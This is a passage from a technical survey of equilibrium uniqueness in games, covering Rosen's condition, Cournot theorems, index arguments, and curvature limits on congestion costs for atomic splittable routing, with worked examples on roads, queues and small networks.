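which is strictly convex when |b| < 1. With b = 2, its lowest points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (1/3, 1/3) is a saddle, from which P falls in one direction and rises in another. Altman and colleagues remark that a potential with a unique optimum gives a unique equilibrium. Without convexity, that holds only under a strict reading of "optimum". If agent 1's last term becomes −1.1x_1, the potential has a single lowest point, (1, 0), but (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.4) are still equilibria.

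The table compares these four routes on the games above.

| Game | Rosen's condition | Contraction | P-matrix | Strictly convex potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example, b = 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided influence | Yes, with unequal weights | Yes, with rescaled distance | Yes | No |
| Three farms | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ring of three | No | No | Yes | No |

### Bidding for shares

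Some games escape these tests and have a unique equilibrium for reasons of their own. In the Kelly mechanism, named after Frank Kelly, users bid for a divisible resource such as the capacity of a cable. Each receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total T of all bids, and pays its bid. If U_i is the value of a share to user i, its cost is

J_i = x_i − U_i(x_i/T).

Researchers already knew that the equilibrium is unique when each U_i is increasing, concave and smooth. Altman and colleagues wanted to derive this from Rosen's framework, but found that the derivative test fails for two users for any choice of weights, even if each U_i equals the share. They left open whether Rosen's condition still holds. It cannot hold if zero bids are allowed, because a lone bidder gets the whole resource whether it bids 1 or 2. Its marginal cost is therefore the same at both bids, and the sum in Rosen's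 condition is zero for the profiles (1, 0) and (2, 0).

Their extension rescales before comparing. It divides each action by T and multiplies each marginal cost by T, and then requires

the sum over i of r_i (x_i/T(x) − y_i/T(y)) (T(x)g_i(x) − T(y)g_i(y)) > 0

whenever the rescaled profiles differ. Here T may be any non-negative function of the profile that is positive at every equilibrium, and setting T = 1 gives back Rosen's condition. If the only limit on actions is that they cannot be negative, Rosen's proof goes through with small changes and shows that all equilibria have the same rescaled profile.

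For the Kelly mechanism, let p_i be user i's share. Then

T g_i = T − (1 − p_i)U_i′(p_i).

The shares always add up to 1, so the differences in shares add up to zero and the terms in T cancel from the sum. The remaining sum is positive because (1 − p_i)U_i′(p_i) strictly decreases in p_i, so the shares are unique. The total is also unique, because any user with a positive bid has T = (1 − p_i)U_i′(p_i). If one user values the whole cable at 30, another values it at 10, and each values a share in proportion to its size, then the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, the total is 7.5, and the bids are 5.625 and 1.875.

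### Theorems for oligopoly

Economists have a separate stock of uniqueness theorems for Cournot markets, which von Mouche and Quartieri, in *Equilibrium Uniqueness Results for Cournot Oligopolies Revisited*, compare. The shortest proof goes with a theorem of Luis Corchón. Let P(s) be the price at total output s and K_i the production cost of firm i. The theorem requires, for every firm,

P′(s) − K_i″(x_i) < 0 and P′(s) + x_iP″(s) ≤ 0.

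Firm i's marginal profit is P(s) + x_iP′(s) − K_i′(x_i). If we treat x_i and s as separate variables, the two conditions make it strictly decreasing in x_i and never increasing in s. Suppose there are two different equilibria, and call the one with the larger total output the second (if the totals are equal, either will do). Some firm produces more in the second equilibrium, so its marginal profit is strictly lower there than in the first. But its marginal profit is at most zero in the first equilibrium, since it could have produced more, and at least zero in the second, since it could have produced less. This is a contradiction, so there is at most one equilibrium.

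This argument needs no weights, because each firm's profit depends on the other firms only through total output. But it requires each firm's marginal profit to fall as total output rises, which does not always happen. A 1982 theorem by Murphy, Sherali and Soyster drops this requirement. It assumes that firms have no capacity limits, the price P(s) strictly decreases with total output s, industry revenue sP(s) is concave, production costs are convex, and either revenue is strictly concave or all costs are strictly convex. In an example from von Mouche and Quartieri, two firms face a price of 1/(s + 1), and each has a cost of x/100 for producing x units. If one firm raises its output from 3 to 8, the other's best response rises from 16 to 21. There is still only one equilibrium, in which each firm makes about 25 units.

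Ewerhart's theorem allowing somewhat non-convex production costs also gives uniqueness, so the equilibrium in which the two firms make 3.2 units each is the only one. The proof works with a single number, the industry's total output. For each possible total, it finds the output of each firm that would be consistent with that total, then looks for totals that equal the sum of those outputs. Von Mouche uses the same technique to cover prices such as d/s, where industry revenue jumps at zero. Selling at that price is equivalent to competing for shares of a fixed sum d, much as bidders do in the Kelly mechanism.

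### Counting equilibria with signs

In the index argument, each equilibrium has a sign, +1 or −1, and the signs add up to one. When each agent chooses a number from an interval, the sign is that of the determinant of the Jacobian of F at the equilibrium, restricted to the rows and columns of agents whose actions are strictly inside their intervals. If every agent is at an endpoint, the sign is +1. This rule assumes that no determinant is zero and that agents at an endpoint strictly want to go beyond it.

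With two agents, we can see the sum on a graph. Let f(x_1) be agent 1's best response to agent 2's best response to x_1. Equilibria are the points where the graph of f meets the diagonal. The graph starts at or above the diagonal at 0 and ends at or below it at 1. If it is never tangent to the diagonal where they meet, the crossings alternate between downward and upward, beginning and ending with a downward one, so there is exactly one more downward crossing than upward. At an interior equilibrium of the opening example, the slope of f is b² and the determinant is 1 − b², so an upward crossing (a slope above 1) has a negative sign.

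For b = 2, widening both intervals to [0, 2] leaves the equilibria unchanged and puts agent 1's action at (1, 0) strictly inside its range. The determinant at (1/3, 1/3) is −3, so its sign is −1. At (1, 0), only agent 1's action is strictly inside its range, and the determinant is 1, so the sign is +1. By symmetry, the sign at (0, 1) is also +1. The signs sum to 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Because the total must be 1, the sign at (1/3, 1/3) is enough to show that at least two more equilibria exist.

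Beyond two agents, the result comes from topology. Simsek, Ozdaglar and Acemoglu (2007), in *Generalized Poincaré-Hopf Theorem for Compact Nonsmooth Regions*, prove that the indices of the solutions add up to the Euler characteristic of the region, a number that equals 1 for every compact convex set. They use it to derive conditions for uniqueness that apply only at the solutions themselves. If every equilibrium has a plus sign, there can be only one, whatever F does elsewhere. A theorem of Gaudet and Salant for Cournot markets has this form. At each equilibrium, the sum over the firms that produce anything of

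−(P′(s) + x_kP″(s)) / (P′(s) − K_k″(x_k))

must be below 1. Given the theorem's other assumptions, that is exactly the requirement that those firms' Jacobian have a positive determinant. Kolstad and Mathiesen had proved a similar theorem with index theory in 1987, and Gaudet and Salant found a more elementary proof, which also covers equilibria where the sign rule breaks down.

The argument also helps to show that a uniqueness condition cannot be relaxed. Harks does this for splitting users, whose Jacobian depends on how steeply the unit cost of a resource rises. He builds a game with an interior equilibrium where the Jacobian has a negative determinant, so the game must have another equilibrium.

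For finite games with randomising agents, *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) relates the sign of an equilibrium to whether it is sustainable, meaning that it can be made the game's only equilibrium by adding or removing options that are inferior replies to it. In regular games, where the signs are well defined, the sustainable equilibria are exactly those with a plus sign.

### Forecasts and convergence

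A unique equilibrium gives the model a single prediction, but a small change in the costs can still move that prediction a long way. In the opening example with b = 0.99, the only equilibrium is about (0.50, 0.50). Changing agent 1's last term from −x_1 to −1.01x_1 moves it to (1, 0.01). Strong monotonicity limits this movement. If (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) is at least μ‖x − y‖² for all profiles x and y, and a disturbance changes F by at most δ, the equilibrium moves by at most δ/μ. Here μ is 0.01, so the bound allows a disturbance of 0.01 to move the equilibrium by as much as 1.

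Uniqueness also does not ensure that agents find the equilibrium by moving down the slopes of their own costs. Rosen proved that they do under diagonal strict convexity. Let x* be the equilibrium and measure the distance from it by

V = ½ (r_1‖x_1 − x*_1‖² + … + r_n‖x_n − x*_n‖²).

When each agent i moves in the direction −g_i(x), V changes at the rate −(r_1g_1(x) · (x_1 − x*_1) + …). By Rosen's condition and the first-order conditions at x*, this rate is negative everywhere except at x*. If an agent reaches the edge of its action set and has to stop there, V falls at least as fast as it would if the agent could keep moving.

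The ring has no such weights, and gradient play fails there. Near (1/4, 1/4, 1/4), the eigenvalues −1/2 ± 2.6i make any difference between the agents' actions rotate and double in size about every 1.4 units of time. The difference stops growing only when the actions reach the limits 0 and 1. Gradient play can stop only at an equilibrium, and this point is the ring's only equilibrium, so the agents keep circling. The game with costs x_1x_2 and −x_1x_2, from Gadjov and Pavel, is a borderline case where the circles neither grow nor shrink.

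Mertikopoulos and Zhou show that a weaker property, which they call global variational stability, is enough for convergence. It requires F(x) · (x − x*) > 0 for every profile x other than x*. This makes x* the unique equilibrium, and gradient-based learning converges to it with probability 1 even if agents observe their slopes with random errors, provided that their steps shrink at a suitable rate. However, checking this property requires knowing x*.

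Agents who learn by avoiding regret can fail to reach a unique equilibrium. Suppose that the two farms alternate between pumping (2, 6) and (6, 2). Each farm's cost is 64 one day and 48 the next, an average of 56. If a farm pumped a fixed amount y every day, its average cost would be y² − 8y + 72, which is never below 56. Neither farm therefore has any regret, yet they never play the unique equilibrium, (4, 4), although their pumping averages to it. This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over profiles from which no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) shows that in strictly socially concave games the only coarse correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. Linear Cournot markets with strictly convex production costs belong to that class. The farms' game falls just outside it,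 because their combined cost depends only on the total they pump and so does not change when one farm pumps more and the other equally less.

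## How steep a congestion cost may be

When users can split their demand, convex costs guarantee an equilibrium, but not a unique one. The unit price at the farms' well rises linearly with the load, so Rosen's test for uniqueness holds for any number of farms. If a unit cost rises ever faster with the load, the test can fail even though each user's total cost is convex in their own use. How steeply the unit cost can rise before the test fails depends on the number of users.

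### One resource at a time

For n users who take amounts x_1, …, x_n from one resource with load s, the pseudo-gradient is the list of their marginal costs:

F_i(x) = c(s) + x_i c′(s).

Its Jacobian M has 2c′(s) + x_i c″(s) in row i, column i, and c′(s) + x_i c″(s) everywhere else in row i. With several resources there is one such block for each, because the marginal cost of using one resource does not depend on the load on another. It is therefore enough to test the blocks separately. If the users change their amounts by u_1, …, u_n, and these changes add up to σ, then

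u · Mu = c′(s) (u_1² + … + u_n² + σ²) + c″(s) σ (x_1u_1 + … + x_nu_n).

F is monotone if this expression is never negative. The part with c′ is never negative, but the part with c″ can be if the load rises while the heaviest users cut back.

With two users and the unit cost s⁸, F is not monotone, even though both bills are convex because 2c′ + x_i c″ is positive for each user. Suppose user 1 takes 1 unit and user 2 takes nothing, so c′ = 8 and c″ = 56. If user 1 then takes a small amount ε less and user 2 takes 2ε more, the load rises by ε. User 2's marginal cost rises by 24ε. User 1's marginal cost rises by 56ε, even though user 1 uses less, because the unit cost is now steeper and user 1 still pays it on almost a whole unit. Multiplying each user's change in marginal cost by its change in use and adding the products gives 2ε × 24ε − ε × 56ε = −8ε², and this sum could not be negative if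 F were monotone. With s⁷, the same move gives zero.

### The limit on curvature

Let ρ = s c″(s)/c′(s), the same ratio as in the test for convex bills. It is roughly the percentage by which the slope of the unit cost rises when the load rises by one per cent, and it equals p − 1 when c(s) = s^p. Let h_i = x_i/s be user i's share of the load, and let H = h_1² + … + h_n². H is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration. It is 1 if one user has the whole load and 1/n if all the shares are equal.

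If the changes u_i add up to zero, u · Mu is c′ times a sum of squares. Otherwise, scale them so that they add up to 1. Completing the square then gives

u · Mu / c′(s) = 1 + (u_1 + ρh_1/2)² + … + (u_n + ρh_n/2)² − ρ²H/4.

The n numbers in brackets add up to 1 + ρ/2, so their squares add up to at least (1 + ρ/2)²/n, and to exactly that when the numbers are equal. The block therefore passes at a given profile exactly when

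ρ²H ≤ 4 + (2 + ρ)²/n.

With equal shares and a rising, convex unit cost, this holds however large ρ is. But a model that lets users divide the load in any way must also pass at H = 1, where the inequality becomes

(ρ + 2)((n − 1)ρ − 2(n + 1)) ≤ 0.

So ρ must lie between −2 and 2(n + 1)/(n − 1). The lower limit is the condition for convex bills. The upper limit is an extra requirement:

s c″(s) ≤ [2(n + 1)/(n − 1)] c′(s).

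Harks established this limit in July 2026 using an inequality that also gives the worst case, in which one user holds the whole load and cuts back by 1 while each of the others adds 2/(n − 1). For two users, this is the move in the example above.

For a power of the load, the limit on ρ means that the power may be at most 3 + 4/(n − 1).

| Splitting users | Largest ρ | Highest power allowed | Bound printed in 2002 |
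|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 11 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Very many | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The limit is linear in c, so a sum of costs that meet it also meets it, and adding a constant changes nothing. A polynomial without negative coefficients (the constant aside) therefore meets the limit if its highest power does. For other polynomials, the degree alone is not enough to decide. The degree-6 cost (s − 1)⁶ + 6s is increasing and convex, but at a load of 3 its ρ is about 7.3, which is above the limit even for two users. All cubic polynomials without negative coefficients, log(1 + s) and arctan(s) meet the limit for any number of users. So does every smooth concave unit cost with convex bills, because its ρ is never above zero.

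The distance from the limits matters too. Strong monotonicity, which bounds how far a small disturbance can move the equilibrium, holds with the constant

μ = the smallest value, over all loads that can occur, of c′(s) − s c″(s)/γ and c′(s) + s c″(s)/2,

where γ is the largest ρ allowed. If several resources are in use, the smallest μ among them counts. For the unit cost s, μ is 1. For a pure power above 1 it is 0, because the cost is flat at zero load, and a small linear term is enough to make it positive again as long as ρ stays inside the limits.

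### From degree seven to the general bound

The two-user row of the table dates from 1993, when Orda and colleagues reported that polynomial unit costs pass the Jacobian test up to degree 7 but fail it at degree 8. Degree 7 is a borderline case, since u · Mu can be zero when one user holds the whole load. F is still strictly monotone, by Harks's argument, because such a zero can occur only at an end of the straight line between two feasible profiles. If it occurred in the middle, a user who takes nothing there would have to take a negative amount on one side.

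Altman, Başar and colleagues (2002), in *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs*, extended the result to any number of users and to networks in which each link has its own power. Their theorem prints the bound as (3n − 1)/(n − 1). The last inequality of their proof, however, reads

0 < −(p + 1)((n − 1)p − (3n + 1)),

which holds for every positive power p below (3n + 1)/(n − 1). That is the same number as 3 + 4/(n − 1), so the printed formula looks like a sign slip. It then spread. Shimkin, in *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing*, repeats the printed version, although he is one of the authors of the 2002 paper and his survey also gives the two-user limit of 7. Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues, in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, summarise the result as covering polynomials of degree at most three, which is the part that holds for every n.

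The 2002 proof by Altman and colleagues covers some costs that Harks's does not. Harks assumes a continuous second derivative at every load, including zero, which excludes powers such as 1/2 and 3/2. The 2002 proof uses the Jacobian only at positive loads, so it covers any positive power below the bound.

They also found a case in which an equilibrium is efficient. Suppose that all users travel between the same two points and that every link has a unit cost a s^p, with the same p but its own a. A planner chooses the loads that minimise total cost and gives each user i the same fraction α_i of the load on every link. User i's marginal cost on a link is then (1 + pα_i) a s^p, and the planner's is (1 + p) a s^p. The ratio between them is the same on every link, so this division also minimises each user's own cost, given what the others do. It is therefore an equilibrium for any positive p, and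 the only one when p is below the bound.

### Roads

The best-known steep cost comes from road traffic. The US Bureau of Public Roads published a formula in 1964 for the time needed to drive along a road:

t(s) = t_0 (1 + 0.15 (s/u)⁴),

where t_0 is the time on an empty road and u is the road's "practical capacity". Engineers fitted it to freeway data from the 1965 *Highway Capacity Manual*, according to a report from the National Academies Press, which adds that later research found a weaker effect of traffic on speed until a road reaches capacity. The formula is still in common use: *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) takes 0.15 and 4 as its standard values.

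The splitting users here would be haulage or bus companies that each send a fleet through the network and care about the fleet's total travel time. Neither t_0 nor u affects ρ, which is 3 at every load. Up to five companies therefore have a unique equilibrium on any network, but the guarantee doesn't extend to six. Because of the slip in the 2002 theorem, the printed statement covers the fourth power for only two companies, although the proof covers four. Harks adds the borderline case of five.

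With six companies and ρ = 3, however, the Jacobian test fails only where H is above 0.907, which requires one company to have about 95 per cent of the traffic on some road. With very many companies, the threshold for H falls towards 4/9, and a company with about two thirds of a road's traffic is enough for the test to fail. By the index argument, degenerate cases aside, more than one equilibrium can exist only if at least one of them has a road where H is above the threshold.

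The theory guarantees a single forecast for fewer companies when the formula is steeper. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) warns that a power of 4 is meant for use with "practical capacity", an obsolete measure, and lists other values for a road's true capacity. Horowitz recommended a power of 5.5 for freeways in 1991, and Dowling and colleagues recommended 10 for both freeways and arterial roads in 1997. A power of 5.5 is within the limit for two companies but not for three, and a power of 10 is too steep even for two. With ten companies and a power of 10, the Jacobian test fails on a road where one company has about 40 per cent of the traffic and the others split the rest equally.

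### Queues

For the queueing delay 1/(C − s) on a communication link of capacity C, ρ is 2s/(C − s), so the limit on ρ becomes a limit on the load:

s ≤ C(n + 1)/(2n).

The equilibrium is unique if the combined demand of all users is below a certain share of every link's capacity. That share is three quarters for two users and two thirds for three, and half is low enough for any number of users.

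With two users of known demand, the test can succeed at higher loads, because Rosen's condition allows different weights. Suppose every link has a capacity of at least 10 and the users' demands are 8 and 1. On a link of capacity 10, the total of 9 is well above the safe level of 7.5, and the test with equal weights fails when both users send everything over that link. With a weight of 1 on the larger user and 8 on the smaller, the test succeeds at every combination of flows. These weights help because they reduce the influence of the larger user's marginal cost, which causes the failure. They do not depend on the capacities, so the same pair works for the whole network, as Rosen's condition requires.

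This recipe, which sets each user's weight to the other's demand, comes from Orda and colleagues. It can fail even when the two demands add up to less than the capacity of every link, although they state that it always works in that case and Shimkin repeats this. At zero load, the weighted test requires 16r_1r_2 to exceed (r_1 + r_2)², where r_1 and r_2 are the weights, so the test fails if one demand is more than about 13.9 times the other. On links that are nearly full, the recipe fails at a somewhat smaller ratio.

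No fixed weights work if the users together could fill a link. Suppose that user 1 takes almost all of the capacity C and user 2 takes nothing. The Jacobian entry for how user 2's marginal cost responds to its own use then becomes too small, compared with the effect of user 2 on user 1, for any fixed weights to compensate. The method therefore suits only lightly loaded networks, in which any single link could carry everybody's traffic. Richman and Shimkin (2007), in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users*, also note that conditions of Rosen's type break down for this delay function under significant congestion.

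### What "exact" means

Harks proves that the limit on curvature is exact, in a precise sense. Take any collection of nondecreasing unit costs with convex bills and continuous second derivatives. Suppose that whenever c is in the collection, so is αc + β for every positive α and every real β. Then every game with n splitting users, costs from the collection and compact convex action sets has exactly one equilibrium if and only if each cost c in the collection meets two conditions:

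- s c″(s) is at most 2(n + 1)/(n − 1) times c′(s) at every load s.
- c(s) + s c′(s), the marginal cost of a user who is alone on the resource, is strictly increasing in s.

The theorem is about collections of costs and all the games one can build from them. If a cost breaks the limit, some game that uses scaled and shifted copies of it has several equilibria, though many other games with the same cost may have only one. Harks needs the freedom to rescale and shift costs in order to place an equilibrium exactly where the cost is too steep. Adding a constant to a cost, for example, moves the equilibrium without changing the curvature.

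Uniqueness also depends on which action sets are allowed. If the only restriction on a user is a fixed demand to divide over parallel links, the equilibrium is unique for any increasing convex unit cost. In November 2026, Harks extended this result to a wider family of action sets called polymatroids. The weights for two queueing users do not contradict the theorem, because they rely on a bound on each user's demand.

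The farm game breaks one of the conditions, since mains water costs 12 a unit at any load and so has a constant marginal cost. The equilibrium is still unique because each farm has only one source with constant marginal cost, and the amount it pumps determines how much mains water it buys. If two companies both sold mains water at 12 a unit, a farm could split its purchases between them in any proportion, so there would be infinitely many equilibria.

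### Three users and a sixth power

A sixth-power cost has ρ = 5, which exceeds the limit of 4 for three users. Harks uses a three-user game with sixth-power costs to show that adjustment can be unstable. When the extra regularising term in that setting is zero, the game also has several equilibria.

There are three resources, each with the unit cost

c(t) = 119/150 + t⁶/6,

where t is the load. At the starting profile, user 1 takes 0.98 of resource 1 and 0.01 of each of the others, user 2 takes 0.98 of resource 2 and 0.01 of each of the others, and so on. Each load is 1. A user can move only along a short line segment: it may reduce its use of its own main resource by θ_i if it raises its use of both other resources by θ_i, where θ_i lies between −0.005 and 0.005. One can think of a factory that must replace one input with a unit of each of two others.

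At a load of 1, c = 0.96 and c′ = 1, so user 1's marginal cost is 0.96 + 0.98 = 1.94 on resource 1 and 0.96 + 0.01 = 0.97 on each of the others. Moving along the segment saves 1.94 and adds 2 × 0.97 = 1.94, so the slope of the user's bill is zero at the starting profile. The slope rises by 11 for each unit of the user's own θ_i, so the bill is strictly convex along the segment and the starting profile is an equilibrium.

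The slope of a user's bill rises by 11 for each unit of the user's own θ and falls by 5.9 for each unit of another user's θ. Dividing these numbers by 3, the squared length of each user's direction of movement, gives the Jacobian restricted to the segments, with 11/3 on the diagonal and −59/30 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are −4/15, for all three users moving together, and 169/30 (twice), for movements that add up to zero. The determinant is negative, so by the index argument there must be other equilibria.

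To find them, let all three users move by the same θ. Every load becomes 1 + θ, and the slope of each user's bill becomes

c(1 + θ) + (1 + θ)⁵ (3θ − 0.96).

At θ = 0.005 the slope is about −0.0038. Each user would like to move further in the same direction but has reached the end of its segment, so this is an equilibrium. At θ = −0.005 the slope is about 0.0042, and by the same reasoning the other ends of the segments form an equilibrium. The signs of the three equilibria add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, as they should.

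This happens for the same reason as in the two-user example. When the other two users move onto resource 1, its load rises even though user 1 is leaving it. The surcharge on user 1's remaining 0.98 units then rises so much that user 1 wants to leave faster. Each user's cost is about 0.950 at the lower ends, 0.960 in the middle and 0.970 at the upper ends. All three therefore prefer the equilibrium in which each keeps to its own resource, but none of them can bring it about alone.

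Harks also builds counterexamples on directed networks without loops, where costs are positive and users simply choose routes, so the result does not depend on segments of an unusual shape. With three users and nonconstant polynomial costs that have no negative coefficients, six is the lowest degree at which several equilibria can occur.

### Adjustment over time

The same limit decides whether a common kind of adjustment settles down. In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method for minimising a function by repeatedly minimising a linear approximation to it. In the version for games, each user looks at its current marginal costs and heads for the action y_i that minimises

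F_i(x) · y_i + (η/2)‖y_i‖²,

while the others do the same. The user moves towards this target at a speed equal to its distance from it. The term with η > 0 is the regularisation. It keeps the target from jumping between distant actions, at the price of moving the resting point slightly away from the Nash equilibrium.

Harks proves that, for collections of costs closed under scaling and shifting, the resting points are stable in every n-user game and for every η if and only if all the costs meet the curvature limit. The condition that c(s) + s c′(s) be strictly increasing is no longer needed, because the regularisation provides the strictness. For costs within the limit, play reaches the resting point from any start. To see why, let V be the total amount by which the users could lower the expressions above if each jumped to its target. V is zero only at rest, and when F is monotone, V falls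 at a rate of at least η times the square of the speed of play.

In the three-user game, Harks sets η = 0.03 and raises the constant in the unit cost to 3083/3750, which keeps the starting profile at rest. Near a resting point inside the action sets, a displacement along an eigenvector of the restricted Jacobian with eigenvalue μ grows or shrinks at the rate −1 − μ/η. For μ = −4/15, the rate is 71/9, or about 7.9. If all three users start slightly to one side of the resting point, their distance from it more than doubles every tenth of a unit of time until they approach the ends of their segments.

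On parallel links the adjustment is less fragile. Harks shows that when all users divide fixed demands over the same links, any resting point at which every user uses every link is locally stable, however steep the costs, as long as bills are convex. This is because the restricted Jacobian there has only real, nonnegative eigenvalues, even where F is not monotone. The result is local, so play that starts far from a resting point may behave differently.

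## Which networks guarantee a single equilibrium

A unit cost that breaks the curvature limit still gives only one equilibrium if the users' options are simple enough. How simple they must be depends mainly on the network's layout and how many different users share it.

### Parallel links

Suppose several users each divide a fixed demand over the same links between two points. Orda and colleagues proved that there is exactly one equilibrium if each user's marginal cost on a link strictly increases with the user's own flow when the link's total load is fixed, and with the total load when the user's own flow is fixed. Every strictly increasing convex unit cost meets this condition, however steep, and different users may face different costs on the same link.

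The proof compares two equilibria, x and y. The loads on link e are x_e and y_e, and user i's flows on it are x_ie and y_ie. User i's marginal cost is λ_i on the links it uses in x and κ_i on the links it uses in y.

- If κ_i ≤ λ_i, then y_ie ≤ x_ie on every link where y_e ≥ x_e. Otherwise user i would have more flow in y on a link at least as busy, so its marginal cost there would be higher in y, and κ_i would exceed λ_i.
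- If κ_i ≥ λ_i, then y_ie ≥ x_ie on every link where y_e ≤ x_e, by the same argument with x and y swapped.

Each link carries the same total load in both equilibria, x and y. Suppose instead that some links carry more in y than in x. Users with κ_i ≤ λ_i put no more on any of these busier links in y than in x. Users with κ_i > λ_i put at least as much on each of the other links in y as in x, and since their demand is fixed, they put no more on the busier links in total. Adding up all users, the busier links carry no more in y than in x, which is a contradiction.

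Because the link loads are equal in x and y, each user's flows are equal too. If κ_i were below λ_i, user i's marginal cost would be lower in y, so its flow on every link it uses in y would be smaller than in x. Its flows in y would then add up to less than its demand. The same argument with x and y swapped rules out κ_i > λ_i. So κ_i = λ_i, and the two facts above give y_ie = x_ie on every link.

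Unlike Rosen's test, the proof never adds up different users' marginal costs, so steepness doesn't matter. For example, the unit cost s⁸ gives a single equilibrium on parallel links, although it is too steep for two users on a general network.

Orda and colleagues also show that when users face the same costs, a user with a larger demand sends at least as much flow over every link as a user with a smaller one. If two users share two links and take turns playing best responses, they converge to the equilibrium. When one user sends more over a link, the other responds by sending no more there than before, so each user's flow on a link either only rises or only falls from round to round.

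The theorem does need differentiable costs. Harks and Timmermans (2018), in *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, describe two users with one unit each. User 1 can use links 1 and 2, and user 2 can use links 2 and 3. Links 1 and 3 cost 4s per unit, while link 2 costs s up to a load of 1 and 10s − 9 beyond it. Suppose user 1 puts 0.4 on link 2 and user 2 puts 0.6 there, so that the load is exactly at the kink. User 1's marginal cost on link 1 is 4.8. It would save only 1.4 per unit by leaving link 2 and would pay 5 per unit to add to it, so it stays put, and so does user 2. The same holds with 0.6 and 0.4, and with every division in which user 1's part lies between 7/18 and 11/18. (The two profiles that Harks and Timmermans print, with parts of 1/3 and 2/3, lie just outside this range.)

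### Identical users on any network

On a general network, users choose routes made of several links. Orda and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is still unique if all users have the same source, destination, demand and costs, and that each of the n users then contributes 1/n of the load on every link.

To prove the equal division, let λ_i(u) be user i's marginal cost of sending flow from node u to the destination. For a link from u to v, the difference λ_i(u) − λ_i(v) is at most user i's marginal cost on the link, with equality if user i uses the link. Suppose that users i and j route differently. Their demands are equal, so the differences between their flows balance at every node. There is therefore a closed loop that goes forward along links where i sends more and backward along links where j sends more. Both users face the same load on a link, so the one that sends more has the higher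 marginal cost. Therefore λ_i − λ_j strictly falls at every step of the loop, which is impossible because the loop returns to its starting node.

With flows divided equally, every user's marginal cost on a link is c(s) + s c′(s)/n. This is the derivative of a strictly convex function of the load,

((n − 1)/n) × (the area under c from 0 to s) + s c(s)/n,

so the equilibrium loads are the ones that minimise the sum of these functions over all links, and there is only one such set of loads.

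Adding up marginal costs also gives a partial result when users' demands differ. If all users share a source, a destination and the same strictly increasing convex unit costs, there is at most one equilibrium in which they all use exactly the same links. In any other equilibrium, some users take links that others avoid.

### Two users and four nodes

In 1993 Orda and colleagues described a four-node network with two equilibria, but its two users, who had equal demands, faced different costs. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the first examples of multiple equilibria in which all users of a link face the same delay, answering a question raised by Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses.

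The paper's smaller example has a source O, a destination D and two nodes between them, A and B. The larger user sends 1425.42125 units from O to D, and the smaller user sends 285.42125. Each sum in the table gives the larger user's flow, then the smaller user's, then the load.

| Links | Delay per unit at load s | Equilibrium 1 | Equilibrium 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O→B and A→D | the larger of 0.55s + 65 and 0.1694s + 293.1103 | 500 + 100 = 600 | 504 + 95 = 599 |
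| O→A and B→D | 0.02s + 670 | 500 + 0 = 500 | 504 + 0 = 504 |
| B→A | 0.06s + 208 | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 95 = 95 |
| O→D | the larger of s + 323.7362 and 0.569915s + 585.8053 | 425.42 + 185.42 = 610.84 | 417.42 + 190.42 = 607.84 |

In equilibrium 1, the marginal delay of the larger user's route O→A→D is 690 + 670 = 1360. On O→A, the delay is 0.02 × 500 + 670 = 680 and the surcharge on the user's own 500 units is 0.02 × 500 = 10, which makes 690. On A→D, the delay is 0.55 × 600 + 65 = 395 and the surcharge is 0.55 × 500 = 275, which makes 670.

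By symmetry, O→B→D also comes to 1360 for the larger user, as does the direct link, with a delay of 934.58 and a surcharge of 425.42. O→B→A→D comes to 1554, so the larger user does not use it. For the smaller user, O→B→A→D and the direct link both come to 1120, and the other two routes to 1130.

In equilibrium 2, the larger user's three used routes come to 1170.12 each and its unused route to 1173.62. The smaller user's two used routes come to 1040.75 each and its unused ones to 1090.75. Each user's total delay is convex in its own flow, so these comparisons show that both profiles are equilibria.

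The delays are piecewise linear, with kinks at loads of about 599.34 and 609.34. Rounding these kinks leaves both equilibria in place, because neither has a load at a kink. Each kink can be rounded over a range of 0.2 on either side, keeping the delay increasing and convex, without changing the delays and slopes at either equilibrium or the marginal delays just calculated. In the earlier game where two agents had a kinked cost, rounding a kink could instead turn infinitely many equilibria into one.

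The example does need a sharp bend. On A→D the slope more than triples as the load rises from 599 to 600, an increase of a sixth of one per cent. The curvature limit for two users would allow the slope to rise by only about one per cent over that range. From equilibrium 1 to equilibrium 2, the larger user puts 4 more units on A→D and the smaller user withdraws 5, so the load falls by 1. The flatter slope at this load cuts the larger user's surcharge from 275 to about 85, so its marginal delay falls although it uses the link more. On O→D the roles are reversed, and the smaller user sends more while the load falls.

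Multiplicity hardly matters for forecasting in this case. Total delay in equilibrium 2 is lower by only about 0.01 per cent for the larger user and 0.3 per cent for the smaller.

### Agreeing cycles

Bhaskar and colleagues found the example by first working out how any two equilibria must be related. The change in each user's flow from one equilibrium to the other balances at every node, so it consists of flow around closed loops, where a decrease on a link counts as flow in the reverse direction. They call a loop an agreeing cycle for a user if that user's change runs all the way round it and the change in total load does not run the opposite way on any of its links.

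No agreeing cycle can exist between two equilibria. From equilibrium 1 to equilibrium 2, the user's flow on the cycle's forward links rises and the load does not fall, so the user's marginal cost there rises. On the backward links the user's flow falls and the load does not rise, so the user's marginal cost there falls. In equilibrium 1 the user could have shifted flow from the backward links to the forward ones, so the forward links must have cost at least as much at the margin. They must therefore cost strictly more in equilibrium 2, but then the user could lower its cost by shifting flow back, which contradicts equilibrium.

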